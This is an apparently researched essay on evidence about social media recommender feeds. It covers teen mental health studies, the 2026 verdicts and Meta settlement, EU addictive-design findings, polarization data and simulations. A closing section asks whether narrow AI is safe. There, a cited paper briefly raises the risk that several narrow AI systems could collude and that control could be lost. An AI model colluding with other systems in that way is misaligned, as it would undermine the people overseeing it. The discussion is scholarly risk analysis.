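Depression among American teenage girls more than doubled between 2010 and 2021, according to a large government survey. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Haidt argues that smartphones and social media were a major cause. He cites the timing, similar trends in several other countries, and the sharper decline in mental health among girls, who use social media more heavily than boys. In a review of the book for *Nature*, the psychologist Candice Odgers replied that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and had mostly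 found none, small ones or a mixture. She also argued that existing mental health problems may lead young people to use these platforms more, or differently.

Much of the dispute is about how to interpret small correlations. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt, Jean Twenge and colleagues reanalysed the same kind of data, separating girls from boys and social media from television and other screens. They found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 for girls and social media. A correlation of 0.2 explains only 4% of the variation, but that can matter a great deal when the outcome is depression and almost every girl is exposed.

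A correlation of either size could arise without social media causing the harm. A girl may turn to Instagram because she is lonely, and a girl whose parents neglect her may both sleep badly and stay online all night. Studies that follow the same children over time help distinguish these explanations, but their results conflict. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten. When a child's social media use rose above its usual level, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, while a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. A University of Manchester study of about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14, published around the start of 2026, found no evidence that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression the following year.

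Compulsive use may be a better measure of risk than time spent. Yunyu Xiao and colleagues (2025) followed 4,285 American children and asked whether they found it hard to stop using social media, felt distressed without it or used it to escape their problems. Children who increasingly reported these problems over the years had about twice the risk of later suicidal behaviour. Total screen time at the start of the study did not predict suicidal behaviour. This supports treating compulsive use as a problem in its own right, although a child who is becoming suicidal for other reasons might also become more attached to a phone.

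In late 2023 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research and concluded that it did not show social media changing adolescents' health at the population level. The committee thought particular features could harm some young people and help others. Haidt's supporters reply that studies of individuals will miss the harm if social media has changed childhood for everyone, including teenagers who don't use it.

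The timing of the increase complicates the case against recommenders, though neither side discusses it much. Teenage depression began to rise in the early 2010s, but Instagram showed posts in chronological order until 2016, and TikTok reached the United States only in 2018. Facebook and YouTube already had recommenders in the early 2010s, so ranking could have contributed from the start. But if Instagram contributed to the early part of the increase, it did so through something other than ranking.

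### Which studies test the ranking

The table sorts the main evidence by what the researchers or the company changed. The last four rows come from feed experiments described in earlier sections.

| Study | What changed | Main result | Does it isolate ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues: payments and limits | Time on several apps | People cut down, and some of the fall lasted | No |
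| Facebook deactivation, 2018 | The whole product | Well-being 0.09 SD better | No |
| Facebook and Instagram deactivation, 2020 | The whole product | Emotional state 0.060 and 0.041 SD better | No |
| Braghieri and colleagues: colleges | Access to a site without a feed | Mental health about 0.085 SD worse | No, there was no feed to rank |
| Meta 2020: chronological feed | Ranking | About a fifth less time on the platforms | Yes, for time spent |
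| Stray and colleagues: five new rankers | Ranking and some added posts | No significant effect on well-being | Mostly |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues: toxic posts hidden | Which posts people saw | Anxiety and depression 0.15 SD worse | No, but it tests selection of content |
| Luo and colleagues: bedtime reminders | At most one boosted video | Late-night use rose and stayed higher | Partly, for time spent |

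The studies that changed what a feed contained provide no evidence that engagement ranking damages the average user's mental health. But there are few of them, and two covered only desktop users, most of them adults. Nobody has published a large experiment that gave teenagers a chronological feed on their phones for several months and measured their mental health. Such an experiment would address the dispute more directly than any study in the table.

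### The verdicts of March 2026

US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so people who sue over addiction focus on how the apps are designed. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that this protection did not block the state's design claims against Meta, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

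By then two juries had found against Meta. On 24 March, a New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed penalties of $375 million, or $5,000 per violation. That case was largely about whether Meta had misled the public about children's safety, including from sexual predators, so it adds little to the evidence on compulsive use. In August a New Mexico court also ordered Meta to pay $567 million towards repairing the harm, and limited under-18s' accounts to 90 hours a month.

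The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. In Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026), one campaigner said the two verdicts had ended the industry's "free rein to addict and harm children".

In June a judge rejected Meta and Google's requests to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube followed within days.

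A second trial over individual claims was due to begin in Los Angeles that autumn (Reuters, *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test of Youth Social Media Addiction*, 28 October 2026). Meta settled on 30 October, during jury selection, leaving Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as the only defendant. CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026) reported that Snap settled on 2 November, after Meta, TikTok and YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, had done so. The trial ended without a verdict, so the March jury remained the only one to have decided an individual's claim.

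### Meta's settlement with the states

Meta's largest settlement came from a lawsuit that a group of states filed in 2023. The states accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram in ways that drove compulsive use by children, misleading the public about the risks, and illegally collecting data on children under 13. The trial began in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026, and the two sides announced the settlement eight days later. It covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas made a separate deal worth more than $1 billion.

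Reports usually put the value at $17 billion. PPC Land calculated from the documents that the maximum is $17.2 billion over ten years, of which about $12.2 billion is guaranteed. Nearly all the rest depends on Snap, TikTok and YouTube accepting comparable rules and on further conditions about payments. The total also includes $459 million for unrelated claims about sharing Facebook users' data.

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18:

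- a default limit of two hours a day, and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift;
- no notifications at night or during school hours by default;
- no counts of likes or reactions;
- no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery;
- an option to use a feed without personalized recommendations;
- an independent auditor to check that Meta complies.

The daily limit covers Facebook and Instagram together, but time spent on messaging or on videos of 22 minutes or longer doesn't count towards it. Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and show them a notice after any 15 minutes of continuous use.

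Only the feed option fundamentally changes the recommender. Teenagers will be able to choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow, and Meta must remind them of the choice every 90 days unless they turn the reminders off. The ranked feed can remain the default. Most of the other terms deal with the time teenagers spend, the notifications that bring them back and the like counts they use to compare themselves with others. This focus fits the research fairly well, since the evidence against the whole product is stronger than the evidence against ranking.

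None of this had produced results by early December 2026. The feed option and the pauses are due in late December, and the time limits by late February 2027. The terms apply only in the states that joined, so researchers should be able to compare teenagers there with teenagers in Florida, which did not join. But several features will change within a few months, so it will be hard to tell which change made a difference.

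Meta denies the allegations and any liability, and under the agreement the settlement is not an admission of wrongdoing. Meta had good reasons to settle even if it believed it would probably win. According to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts considered unlikely or even impossible. If a penalty that large had been realistic, a 1.3% chance of paying it would have had a higher expected cost than the whole settlement.

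### What Meta's own research found

The states' investigation followed newspaper reports, beginning with the Wall Street Journal's in 2021, that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health and body image. In the best-known internal finding, about a third of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they felt bad about their bodies. Meta replied that the question covered only girls who already felt bad, and that among teenagers who struggled with most other problems, more said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Teenagers' accounts of what causes their feelings are also unreliable evidence, whether they say Instagram helps or hurts.

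In 2020, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. According to court filings that revealed the study in late 2025, people who stopped reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. Meta ended the project. Its staff had said that media coverage of Facebook might have influenced the participants, and a spokesman later said the method was flawed.

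That objection is reasonable, since participants in the academic deactivation studies could have been influenced in the same way. The result also roughly matches what those studies found. Project Mercury matters more as evidence of what Meta knew. A company that finds signs of harm, stops investigating and keeps reassuring the public can be at fault even if the harm turns out to be small.

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in Oakland that the company designed its products around how often and how long people used them, even when this was bad for their mental health. He said that Meta earns nothing from people who put the product down, the Associated Press reported. His testimony supports the view that much of the optimizing happened in the outer loop of product testing, run by people with commercial targets. Those people can use tests to adjust the ranking model,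 but also how many notifications to send and whether the next video starts automatically.

### European findings on addictive design

The European Commission has gone further than the American courts in criticizing recommenders themselves. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission based this partly on its view that infinite scroll could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false", according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

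On 10 July the European Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram. Its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and "highly personalised recommender systems". According to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), the Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". The article also calls the decision's legal basis contestable.

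A third finding, on 6 November, was about TikTok's recommender alone. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* alleges that the more someone interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed shows. The Commission calls this a "rabbit hole", but it is closer to a filter bubble, because the videos need not become more extreme. This can happen without long-term planning, because a myopic system will show a sad teenager more sad videos if she watches them.

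All three findings are preliminary, and the companies can still reply. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission doesn't have to show that a feed has made anyone ill, because a platform can break the law by failing to assess a risk properly or to take reasonable steps against it.

### Whether the verdicts outran the science

A civil jury in the United States decides whether a claim is more likely true than not. The Los Angeles jurors had to decide whether the companies had been negligent and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming one woman. They did not have to estimate how many other people the apps had harmed, or how much of her harm came from the ranking and how much from notifications, counts of likes or other people's behaviour. The two sides also selected their evidence to win the case, whereas a scientific review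 is supposed to consider all the relevant evidence.

The Los Angeles verdict and surveys that find small average effects don't contradict each other. A jury could correctly find that a restaurant's peanut sauce killed a customer with an allergy, although peanuts do most people no harm. The peanut verdict would be almost no evidence of how peanuts affect a nation's health, and a study showing that the average diner was fine would not prove the jury wrong.

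Critics of the verdicts cite those small average effects. They argue that if experts who have studied hundreds of thousands of teenagers can't agree that social media causes depression, twelve jurors are unlikely to have identified its effect on one person whose life contained many other possible causes. Meta argued at the trial that the plaintiff's problems came largely from her difficult home life. Critics also doubt that a court can separate design from content, since nobody would become addicted to scrolling endlessly through dull videos. If the harm depends on which videos people see, lawsuits over design may be a way to get around the legal protection for speech. A company that faces thousands of similar claims may also remove features that help some teenagers, such as recommendations that lead an isolated gay teenager to others like him.

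Defenders of the verdicts reply that the law has never required proof that a product harms the average customer. A manufacturer must take reasonable care and warn people about dangers it knows of, and internal documents are good evidence of what Meta knew. Defenders can also point out that waiting for scientific agreement rewards the companies for keeping the best data to themselves, and that tobacco companies spent decades insisting the science was unsettled.

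The comparison with tobacco makes the plaintiffs' case look stronger than it is. The evidence that smoking causes cancer was overwhelming by the time the cigarette companies paid the states in 1998, and the evidence that social media harms mental health is much weaker. The critics are right that a $6 million award and a $17 billion settlement add almost nothing to the evidence on social media. But Meta could add to it by randomly assigning consenting teenagers to ranked and chronological feeds and publishing the effects on their sleep and mood, an experiment that is hard for outsiders to run. When Meta settled with the states, it announced an independent research foundation that would receive data from users who agreed to share it. PPC Land found no mention of the foundation in the agreement, so the settlement doesn't oblige Meta to create it.

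## From effects on individuals to harm across a society

The clearest measured effects of feeds on political attitudes are small. Switching on X's ranked feed moved opinions on issues by 0.12 standard deviations, and redesigned feeds reduced hostility between parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. The fourth premise of the argument from recommenders requires effects like these to add up to serious harm across a society, and the fifth requires that the society would have avoided the harm without the recommender. A survey of scattered users can't show whether either premise holds. A small average shift can matter in a population of millions, but a society can grow angrier for reasons unrelated to feeds.

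### Small shifts in a large population

Suppose an attitude follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and a feed moves everyone by the same amount in the same direction. The table shows how many people end up past three fixed points on the original scale.

| Shift | Above the old median | More than 2 SD above the old average | More than 3 SD above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 2.3% | 0.13% |
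| 0.03 SD | 51.2% | 2.4% | 0.15% |
| 0.12 SD | 54.8% | 3.0% | 0.20% |

The proportional change is largest at the extremes. A shift of 0.12 SD enlarges the group beyond 2 SD by about a third and the group beyond 3 SD by nearly half. In a country of 100 million adults, that shift would put about 730,000 more people beyond 2 SD, while a shift of 0.03 SD would add about 170,000. If everyone above the old median voted for one party and everyone below it for the other, the larger shift would turn a tie into a win by almost ten points. The actual effect on elections would likely be smaller, because the people in the X experiment changed their opinions without changing their party identity.

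The calculation also assumes that everyone uses the feed. If only one adult in five did, and the rest stayed as they were, a shift of 0.12 SD among users would put 51.0% of the population above the old median and 2.4% beyond 2 SD. An uneven shift with the same average can put more people at the extremes. If 6% of people moved by 2 SD and nobody else moved, the average shift would still be 0.12 SD, but 5.1% of the population would be beyond 2 SD, more than twice the original share.

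Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro report in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* that Americans who identified with a party rated their own side 27.4 points higher than the other in 1978 and 56.3 points higher in 2020. The redesigned feeds narrowed this gap by 1.5 points, about a twentieth of the rise. Even an effect five times as large would be only about a quarter of the rise.

### What experiments on individuals miss

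A platform-wide effect is the effect of changing an algorithm for everyone at once, including how friends, authors and the media respond. It could well be several times larger than the effect of changing it for one person whose friends all keep their usual feeds.

Suppose a new ranking directly changes each person's attitude by d, and each person also moves by a fraction s of the average change among their friends. An experiment on scattered individuals measures only d. If everyone's feed changes, the total change T includes the friends' influence, so T = d + sT, which gives

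T = d / (1 − s)

A measured effect of 0.03 SD becomes 0.06 SD across the platform if s is 0.5, and 0.15 SD if s is 0.8. None of the feed experiments measured s. Stray and colleagues expect friends to strengthen the effect of their redesigned feeds, because related experiments found that less polarized users like and share less polarizing posts.

They think the incentives of people who write posts may matter even more. No politician would write differently for a few thousand experimental feeds, but many might if Facebook changed its ranking for everyone. European parties told the company that they had written differently after its 2018 ranking change. Newspapers and broadcasters then report on what politicians post, so the effects can reach people who have never used Facebook.

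Earlier exposure can also hide an effect, since a few months on a different feed may not undo years on a ranked one.

### Why the total could also be smaller

An effect on individuals can fade as people get used to a change. Stray and colleagues cite a review of attempts to reduce partisan hostility, most of them one-off sessions. These narrowed the gap in warmth by 5.4 points on average, but there were serious doubts about how long the benefit lasted. If half of a direct effect of 0.03 SD wore off and the influence of friends then doubled what remained, the total would be 0.03 SD again. Stray and colleagues think their own six-month result had already settled, since users usually take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, though politicians and newspapers may take much longer.

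The effect found in a short experiment also can't be multiplied by years of use to estimate the long-term effect. At 0.12 SD every seven weeks, X's ranked feed would move users by almost 0.9 SD in a year, which doesn't fit the data from Gauthier and colleagues. On their measure, 33.4% of people who stayed on the chronological feed were hostile to Ukraine's president, compared with 40.9% of those who had just switched to the ranked feed and 41.0% of those who had used it all along. The long-standing users may have had different politics to begin with, but their answers give no sign that the shift keeps growing.

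Some effects cancel out when everyone is subject to them. A party that learns to write for the algorithm gains readers at first, but its advantage shrinks once its rivals do the same, because a feed has only so many places at the top. People who see fewer provocative posts on one site may look for them on another, as some participants did when researchers hid toxic posts from them.

### Trends across countries and age groups

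Facebook and YouTube operate in nearly every democracy, so if ranking were the main cause of partisan hostility, hostility should have risen in most of them. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro combined 149 surveys from twelve wealthy countries, covering about four decades. Hostility rose fastest in the United States, by 5.6 points per decade. It rose more slowly in Switzerland, France, Denmark, Canada and New Zealand, and fell in Japan, Australia, Britain, Norway, Sweden and Germany. Ferreira da Silva (*In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies*, 2025) likewise reads the earlier research as showing that the rise in the United States has no parallel in other democracies.

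Most of those four decades came before ranked feeds, so the later years are more relevant. After 2000 the trend was upward in ten of the twelve countries, which fits the case against feeds better, but only the rise in the United States and the fall in Germany were statistically distinguishable from no change. American hostility was already increasing before social media existed, but the gap grew about three times as fast after 2000, by 0.93 points a year compared with 0.28 before. The economists chose 2000 as the dividing line, so these figures don't show when the acceleration began.

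Boxell and colleagues also compared each country's trend with possible causes. Hostility did not grow significantly faster in countries where online news grew faster. Growth in voters' hostility was most clearly associated with polarization among politicians, though either may cause the other. Twelve countries are too few for firm conclusions about causes.

A defender of the argument can reply that a feed amplifies divisions only where they are already deep. This is plausible and matches the finding that VKontakte increased hate crime only in Russian cities with strong nationalist feeling. It also narrows the claim, because the harm would then depend on the society as well as the software.

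Differences between age groups are harder to explain with this argument. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro combined eight measures of polarization among American adults in *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization* (2017). Polarization had grown most in the groups least likely to use the internet and social media, and more among people over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39. In their model, the internet accounted for only a small share of the recent growth.

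Spillovers could explain part of this. If social media polarized the young, politicians and broadcasters might have become more extreme in response and polarized older people too. A research brief based on the study, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts this possibility but says spillovers would have to be quite large relative to the direct effect for the internet to be the main driver. In the formula above, indirect effects are larger than direct ones only if s is more than 0.5.

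The age comparison is also dated. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) found that the platforms' audiences had aged, although the oldest and youngest Americans were increasingly staying off social media altogether. In contrast to the age comparison, *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* found that most studies linked digital media to greater polarization, including studies designed to identify causes. Like the work on countries and age groups, those studies mostly concern the internet or social media as a whole, so they can't separate the effects of ranking from those of access.

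### Cable television and WhatsApp

Partisan television offers one explanation for the age pattern, since older Americans watch more of it. Fox News has different channel numbers in different places, and people watch channels with low numbers more. The economists Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu (2017) used this variation to estimate the channel's effect on voting. They found that the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 percentage points among viewers who watched an extra two and a half minutes a week because of a lower channel number. Cable news has no recommender and shows every viewer the same schedule. But cable channels also compete for ratings, so the comparison is stronger evidence against blaming software in particular than against blaming the pursuit of attention.

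WhatsApp is a stronger test, because it delivers private messages in the order they arrive. In 2017 and 2018, false rumours about child kidnappers spread through it in India, and mobs killed at least two dozen people. No algorithm chose those messages, and WhatsApp couldn't read them. People passed the rumours on out of fear, and often because a relative or neighbour had sent them.

So deadly rumours can spread without a recommender, and some of what critics blame on feeds would probably happen without them. But a feed could still make such rumours worse. WhatsApp's response also shows that design matters even where there is no ranking. It limited how many chats a user could forward a message to at once, and in 2020 it reported that a tighter limit on heavily forwarded messages had cut their spread by 70%.

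### A simulated network without ranking

Researchers can't rerun the past fifteen years without recommenders, but they can simulate social networks without ranking. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes a simulation with 500 users, each played by a language model with a description based on a real respondent to an American election survey. The users could post about the news, repost and follow one another. After 10,000 steps, only about 8% of follower links crossed party lines, and a tenth of the users had at least three-quarters of the followers. Strong partisans were slightly more popular than moderates.

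Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms, but their basic network used a simple one, which filled half of each ten-post timeline with heavily reposted material from strangers. Their chronological version is a better test because it showed strangers' newest posts instead. The most popular user's follower count fell from about 203 to 56, so ranking had been concentrating attention. But partisan clustering did not fall, and the link between extreme views and popularity became stronger.

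One explanation is that reposts shape who follows whom. Users discover new accounts through reposts from people they already follow, and users repost what provokes them. Partisan reactions therefore determine who gains followers, even when no algorithm ranks the posts.

The most damaging criticism comes partly from Törnberg himself. The original descriptions of the simulated users listed, among other instructions, whom each user loved and hated. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) used the same framework but removed those lists, along with each user's party and past vote, while keeping their general ideology. With the full descriptions, almost no links crossed party lines. With the shortened ones, the share rose towards 21.5%, the rate among American state legislators on Twitter. The simulated users were also too partisan before they had interacted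 with anyone, with a gap in warmth between the parties 15 points wider than that of the real people they represented.

The segregation therefore came largely from the descriptions, so this result doesn't support the claim that ranking caused it. Michailidis and colleagues warn against simply adopting the version that looks most realistic, since none of their versions matched every real-world benchmark.

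Another simulation produced the opposite result. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026) found that opinions were more polarized and more extreme with recommendations than without, by up to 0.12 on scales from 0 to 1 (a different unit from the 0.12 SD on X). But their recommender added connections or showed each post to extra people, so users with recommendations also saw more posts, which may explain some of the difference.

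Results like these can depend on trivial choices. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed only the layout of the text describing a player in a simple game of cooperation. One model's rate of cooperation changed by up to 76 percentage points, while another's changed by one point. They also found that details of network structure shifted polarization in a simulated echo chamber. Larooij and Törnberg (2026), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, call validation the field's central problem. Until researchers can validate these simulations against real behaviour, they can use them to suggest how clustering might arise without ranking, but not to estimate how much of it would.

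### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

Because of their design, studies of individuals cannot detect the harm a product does by leaving out people who don't use it. A student may dislike Instagram and still use it because everyone else does, and quitting alone would mean missing out. Economists usually measure a product's value to someone by how much money they would demand to give it up. For this student, that amount would partly measure the harm of being left out, which Instagram itself creates.

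Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured this with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They then offered a collective choice, in which all participating students at the university, including the person answering, would deactivate. The choices could have real consequences, because the researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation at any university where they recruited two-thirds of the students.

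| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users needed to quit alone | $59 | $47 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $28 | $10 |
| Average amount non-users would pay for everyone to quit | $67 | $39 |
| Users who would be better off without the platform | 64% | 48% |

TikTok users demanded $59 to leave the app on their own but offered $28 to have everyone leave, a difference of $87. When the researchers asked why people stayed, the most common answer was fear of missing out. Students placed a large positive value on keeping map apps in the same kind of test, so a general dislike of technology companies or phones doesn't explain the result. The version that Bursztyn and colleagues published in December 2025 reports the same reversal from positive to negative value.

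This is the best evidence that a platform can leave many of its users worse off even though each of them chooses to use it. It also answers an objection to the simple model of compulsive use, in which people avoid any platform that makes them worse off than they would be without it. People may be comparing using the platform with being off it while all their friends are still on it.

The evidence is from college students, who may be unusually dependent on their classmates, and participants thought the mass deactivation of Instagram had only about a 45% chance of going ahead. More importantly for the fifth premise, the trap doesn't depend on ranking. Bursztyn and colleagues also found that 44% of people who had bought luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex said they would prefer a world without them. A chronological Instagram could trap people too, if their friends were on it. A recommender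 may deepen the trap by keeping those friends there longer, but this study didn't test that.

### Benefits

A claim that recommenders harm a society should also account for what the society would lose without them. Recommenders can introduce people to new musicians, recipes and strangers with the same rare illness, while a feed of accounts they already follow can't. In 2020, Facebook's ranked feed contained less untrustworthy material than the chronological one, at least while the emergency measures were in force. In 2023, Twitter users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall.

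The payment students wanted for quitting TikTok or Instagram on their own suggests that they benefit greatly from the platforms, but much of it reflects their classmates' presence there. Students wanted less if the other participants were also being paid to leave. The amount fell from $59 to $40 for TikTok and from $47 to $36 for Instagram. Some of the remaining value probably comes from strangers' videos, and on TikTok that value comes from the recommender.

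Evidence on ranking alone suggests that it does little to help or harm the average user. In the X experiment, switching the ranked feed on or off had no significant effect on life satisfaction. People who had to change feeds dropped out only slightly more often than those who kept theirs (22.7% against 20.9%), so it seems that few people cared much which feed they had.

Small benefits add up across many users, just as small harms do. If ranking were worth a dollar a month to each of 100 million people, it would be worth $1.2 billion a year. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so by that standard about 90 additional deaths a year would cancel the whole benefit. Many people would refuse this trade however large the benefit, especially when the people who suffer are not the ones who enjoy the feed, as in Myanmar.

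### What would count as society-wide harm

"Harm to society" is too vague to test. Someone could count any bad trend since 2010 as evidence for it, and someone else could dismiss any effect as small. A testable claim would have to meet four conditions:

- It names an outcome for a whole community, including people who don't use the platform, such as the number of hate crimes or the rate of depression.
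- People with different politics would agree that the outcome is bad.
- It compares engagement ranking with a specific alternative, such as a chronological feed for everyone.
- It states in advance how large the net effect must be, after subtracting the benefits.

The table sorts the main findings by the first three.

| Finding | Covers a whole community? | Agreed to be a harm? | Isolates ranking? |
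|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues: more conservative opinions on X | No | No | Yes |
| Stray and colleagues: less hostility with redesigned feeds | No | Mostly | Mostly |
| Facebook use and attacks on refugees in Germany | Yes | Yes | No |
| Facebook's role in Myanmar | Yes | Yes | No |
| Facebook's arrival at American colleges | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bursztyn and colleagues: users who want everyone to quit | Partly | Yes, by users' own judgment | No |
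| Boxell and colleagues: trends in twelve countries | Yes | Mostly | No |

No finding meets all three conditions. Studies that isolate the effect of ranking look at individuals and find small effects, while the studies that find serious harm to communities measure the effect of access to a platform. Some people would consider a conservative shift in opinion harmful and others would consider it an improvement, though both groups might object to a company causing it without being asked. There is more agreement that hostility between parties is harmful, but Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find little evidence that it weakens support for democracy or leads to violence.

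The verdict can depend on the size condition. Suppose the threshold were a tenth of the rise in American partisan hostility since 1978, or 2.9 points. The redesigned feeds narrowed the gap by 1.5 points, which would fall short. If friends' influence doubled that effect to 3.0 points, it would just pass. The dispute over the fourth premise therefore depends heavily on s, which nobody has measured.

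A platform could measure how its ranking affects people both directly and through their friends and neighbours by changing it for whole towns at once. Towns' average attitudes might differ by 0.1 SD after researchers adjust for their past levels. In that case, with 100 towns on each feed and enough people surveyed in each, a difference of 0.03 SD between the feeds would be about twice its standard error. Comparing these towns with scattered individuals on the same feeds would show how much friends and neighbours add to the effect. National politicians and broadcasters would still write for the whole country, so the experiment would miss part of the platform-wide effect.

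## What the case shows about the safety of narrow AI

If someone ran that trial and found that ranking makes whole towns more hostile, the result would be about feeds, but the argument from recommenders concludes something about narrow AI in general. The step from feeds to narrow AI matters because some writers on AI risk want developers to build powerful narrow systems instead of general ones.

### Proposals to keep AI narrow

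The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that governments should stop companies from building AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and more capable than people. He recommends instead "Tool AI", which avoids this combination and stays under human control. One of his examples is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person and does nothing else. Under his proposal, developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful. Developers who could show that a system was narrow, weak or passive would face only ordinary liability.

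A social media feed would easily qualify as narrow. Aguirre would also cap the computing that goes into any model, initially at about fifty times his estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Neither rule depends on how many people a system reaches or how it affects them.

Aguirre does consider feeds, though. He lists "personalized persuasion, attention capture, and manipulation" as a significant threat from tools, and expects companies to generate material tailored so closely to one person that they will find it hard to stop watching. He says only that tools are "probably" manageable, and compares them to a chainsaw, which is dangerous in a different way from a pet tiger. Recommenders are a counterexample to the belief that narrow AI is harmless, but Aguirre doesn't hold that belief. He thinks people can govern the risks of tools as they govern those of other powerful technologies.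 Social media is a discouraging precedent, though by his account governments had barely tried to regulate it. The 2026 settlement with Meta is one of the first large attempts, and it has no results yet.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, recommends that agencies use a narrow tool wherever they have the data and expertise to build one. It attributes much of the safety of narrow AI to the conditions in which developers work, such as bounded tasks, defined data and measurable outputs. A recommender feed has a bounded task, but its data keep changing as users react to what it shows them. Its outputs are measurable, and this is part of the problem, since engagement became the target because it was easy to measure. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which is mainly about general-purpose AI, also warns that narrow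 systems in fields such as advertising can pose significant risks.

### Narrow skill, narrow action and narrow effects

A system has narrow skill if it does one kind of task well, and narrow freedom of action if it can do only a few things, such as moving posts up or down. Its effects are narrow if they stay within the task.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats limits on skill and limits on freedom of action as separate safeguards. Developers can train a system for a single task, such as driving a car, and can also restrict its actions to that task. The paper suggests that such systems might be safe to operate if these limits made a loss of control unlikely enough, but warns that several of them could collude.

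Limiting what a recommender system can do doesn't limit what people do after reading what it selects. X's ranking model can't send a message, spend money or write a post, but people who read the feed can do all of these things, and they can also vote, join a movement or attack someone.

Wide effects aren't always bad. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, could change medicine everywhere if it led to new drugs. But chemists would first have to make each drug, doctors would test it on volunteers, and a regulator would review the results, so someone would probably notice a mistake in the prediction. A feed's recommendations reach people within seconds, and nobody checks them first. It is therefore useful to ask how much a narrow system can change before anyone checks its output.

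Even a system that only answers questions can fail this test if the person asking is malicious. For this reason, Aguirre makes an exception to his own scheme and says an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. Regulators could make a similar exception for systems that select what millions of people read.

### A feed compared with a protein predictor

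Both systems are narrow and outperform people at their tasks. The table compares them on the features that might explain why only one has led to court cases.

| Feature | Social media feed | AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|
| What it acts on | People, who change in response | Proteins, which fold the same way whatever it predicts |
| Objective | Engagement, a loose proxy for what users value | Agreement with shapes measured in laboratories, a close proxy for what biologists want |
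| Learns from its own effects | Yes, because users' reactions become training data | No |
| Deployment | Billions of people, many of them every day | More than two million researchers by 2024 |
| Who profits | The company, by selling attention to advertisers | Its owner and drug developers, mainly when the predictions are right |

The "no" in the third row needs a qualification because DeepMind trained the second version of AlphaFold partly on its own predictions, so an early error could have reinforced itself. But the predictions did not change the proteins' shapes, and laboratory measurements could still expose the error.

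*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) expresses this difference mathematically. In the standard model of a learning system, the probability of the next state s′ depends on the current state s and the action a, written P(s′ | s, a). When people adapt to a system, it changes the world it was trained to predict. The probability then also depends on the system's whole policy π, the rule it uses to choose actions, and is written P_π(s′ | s, a). Trivedi and colleagues expect ordinary training methods to remain effective in narrow domains but worry about settings where people and institutions respond. A feed is narrow but operates in such a setting, so narrowness is a poor guide to which kind of setting a system operates in.

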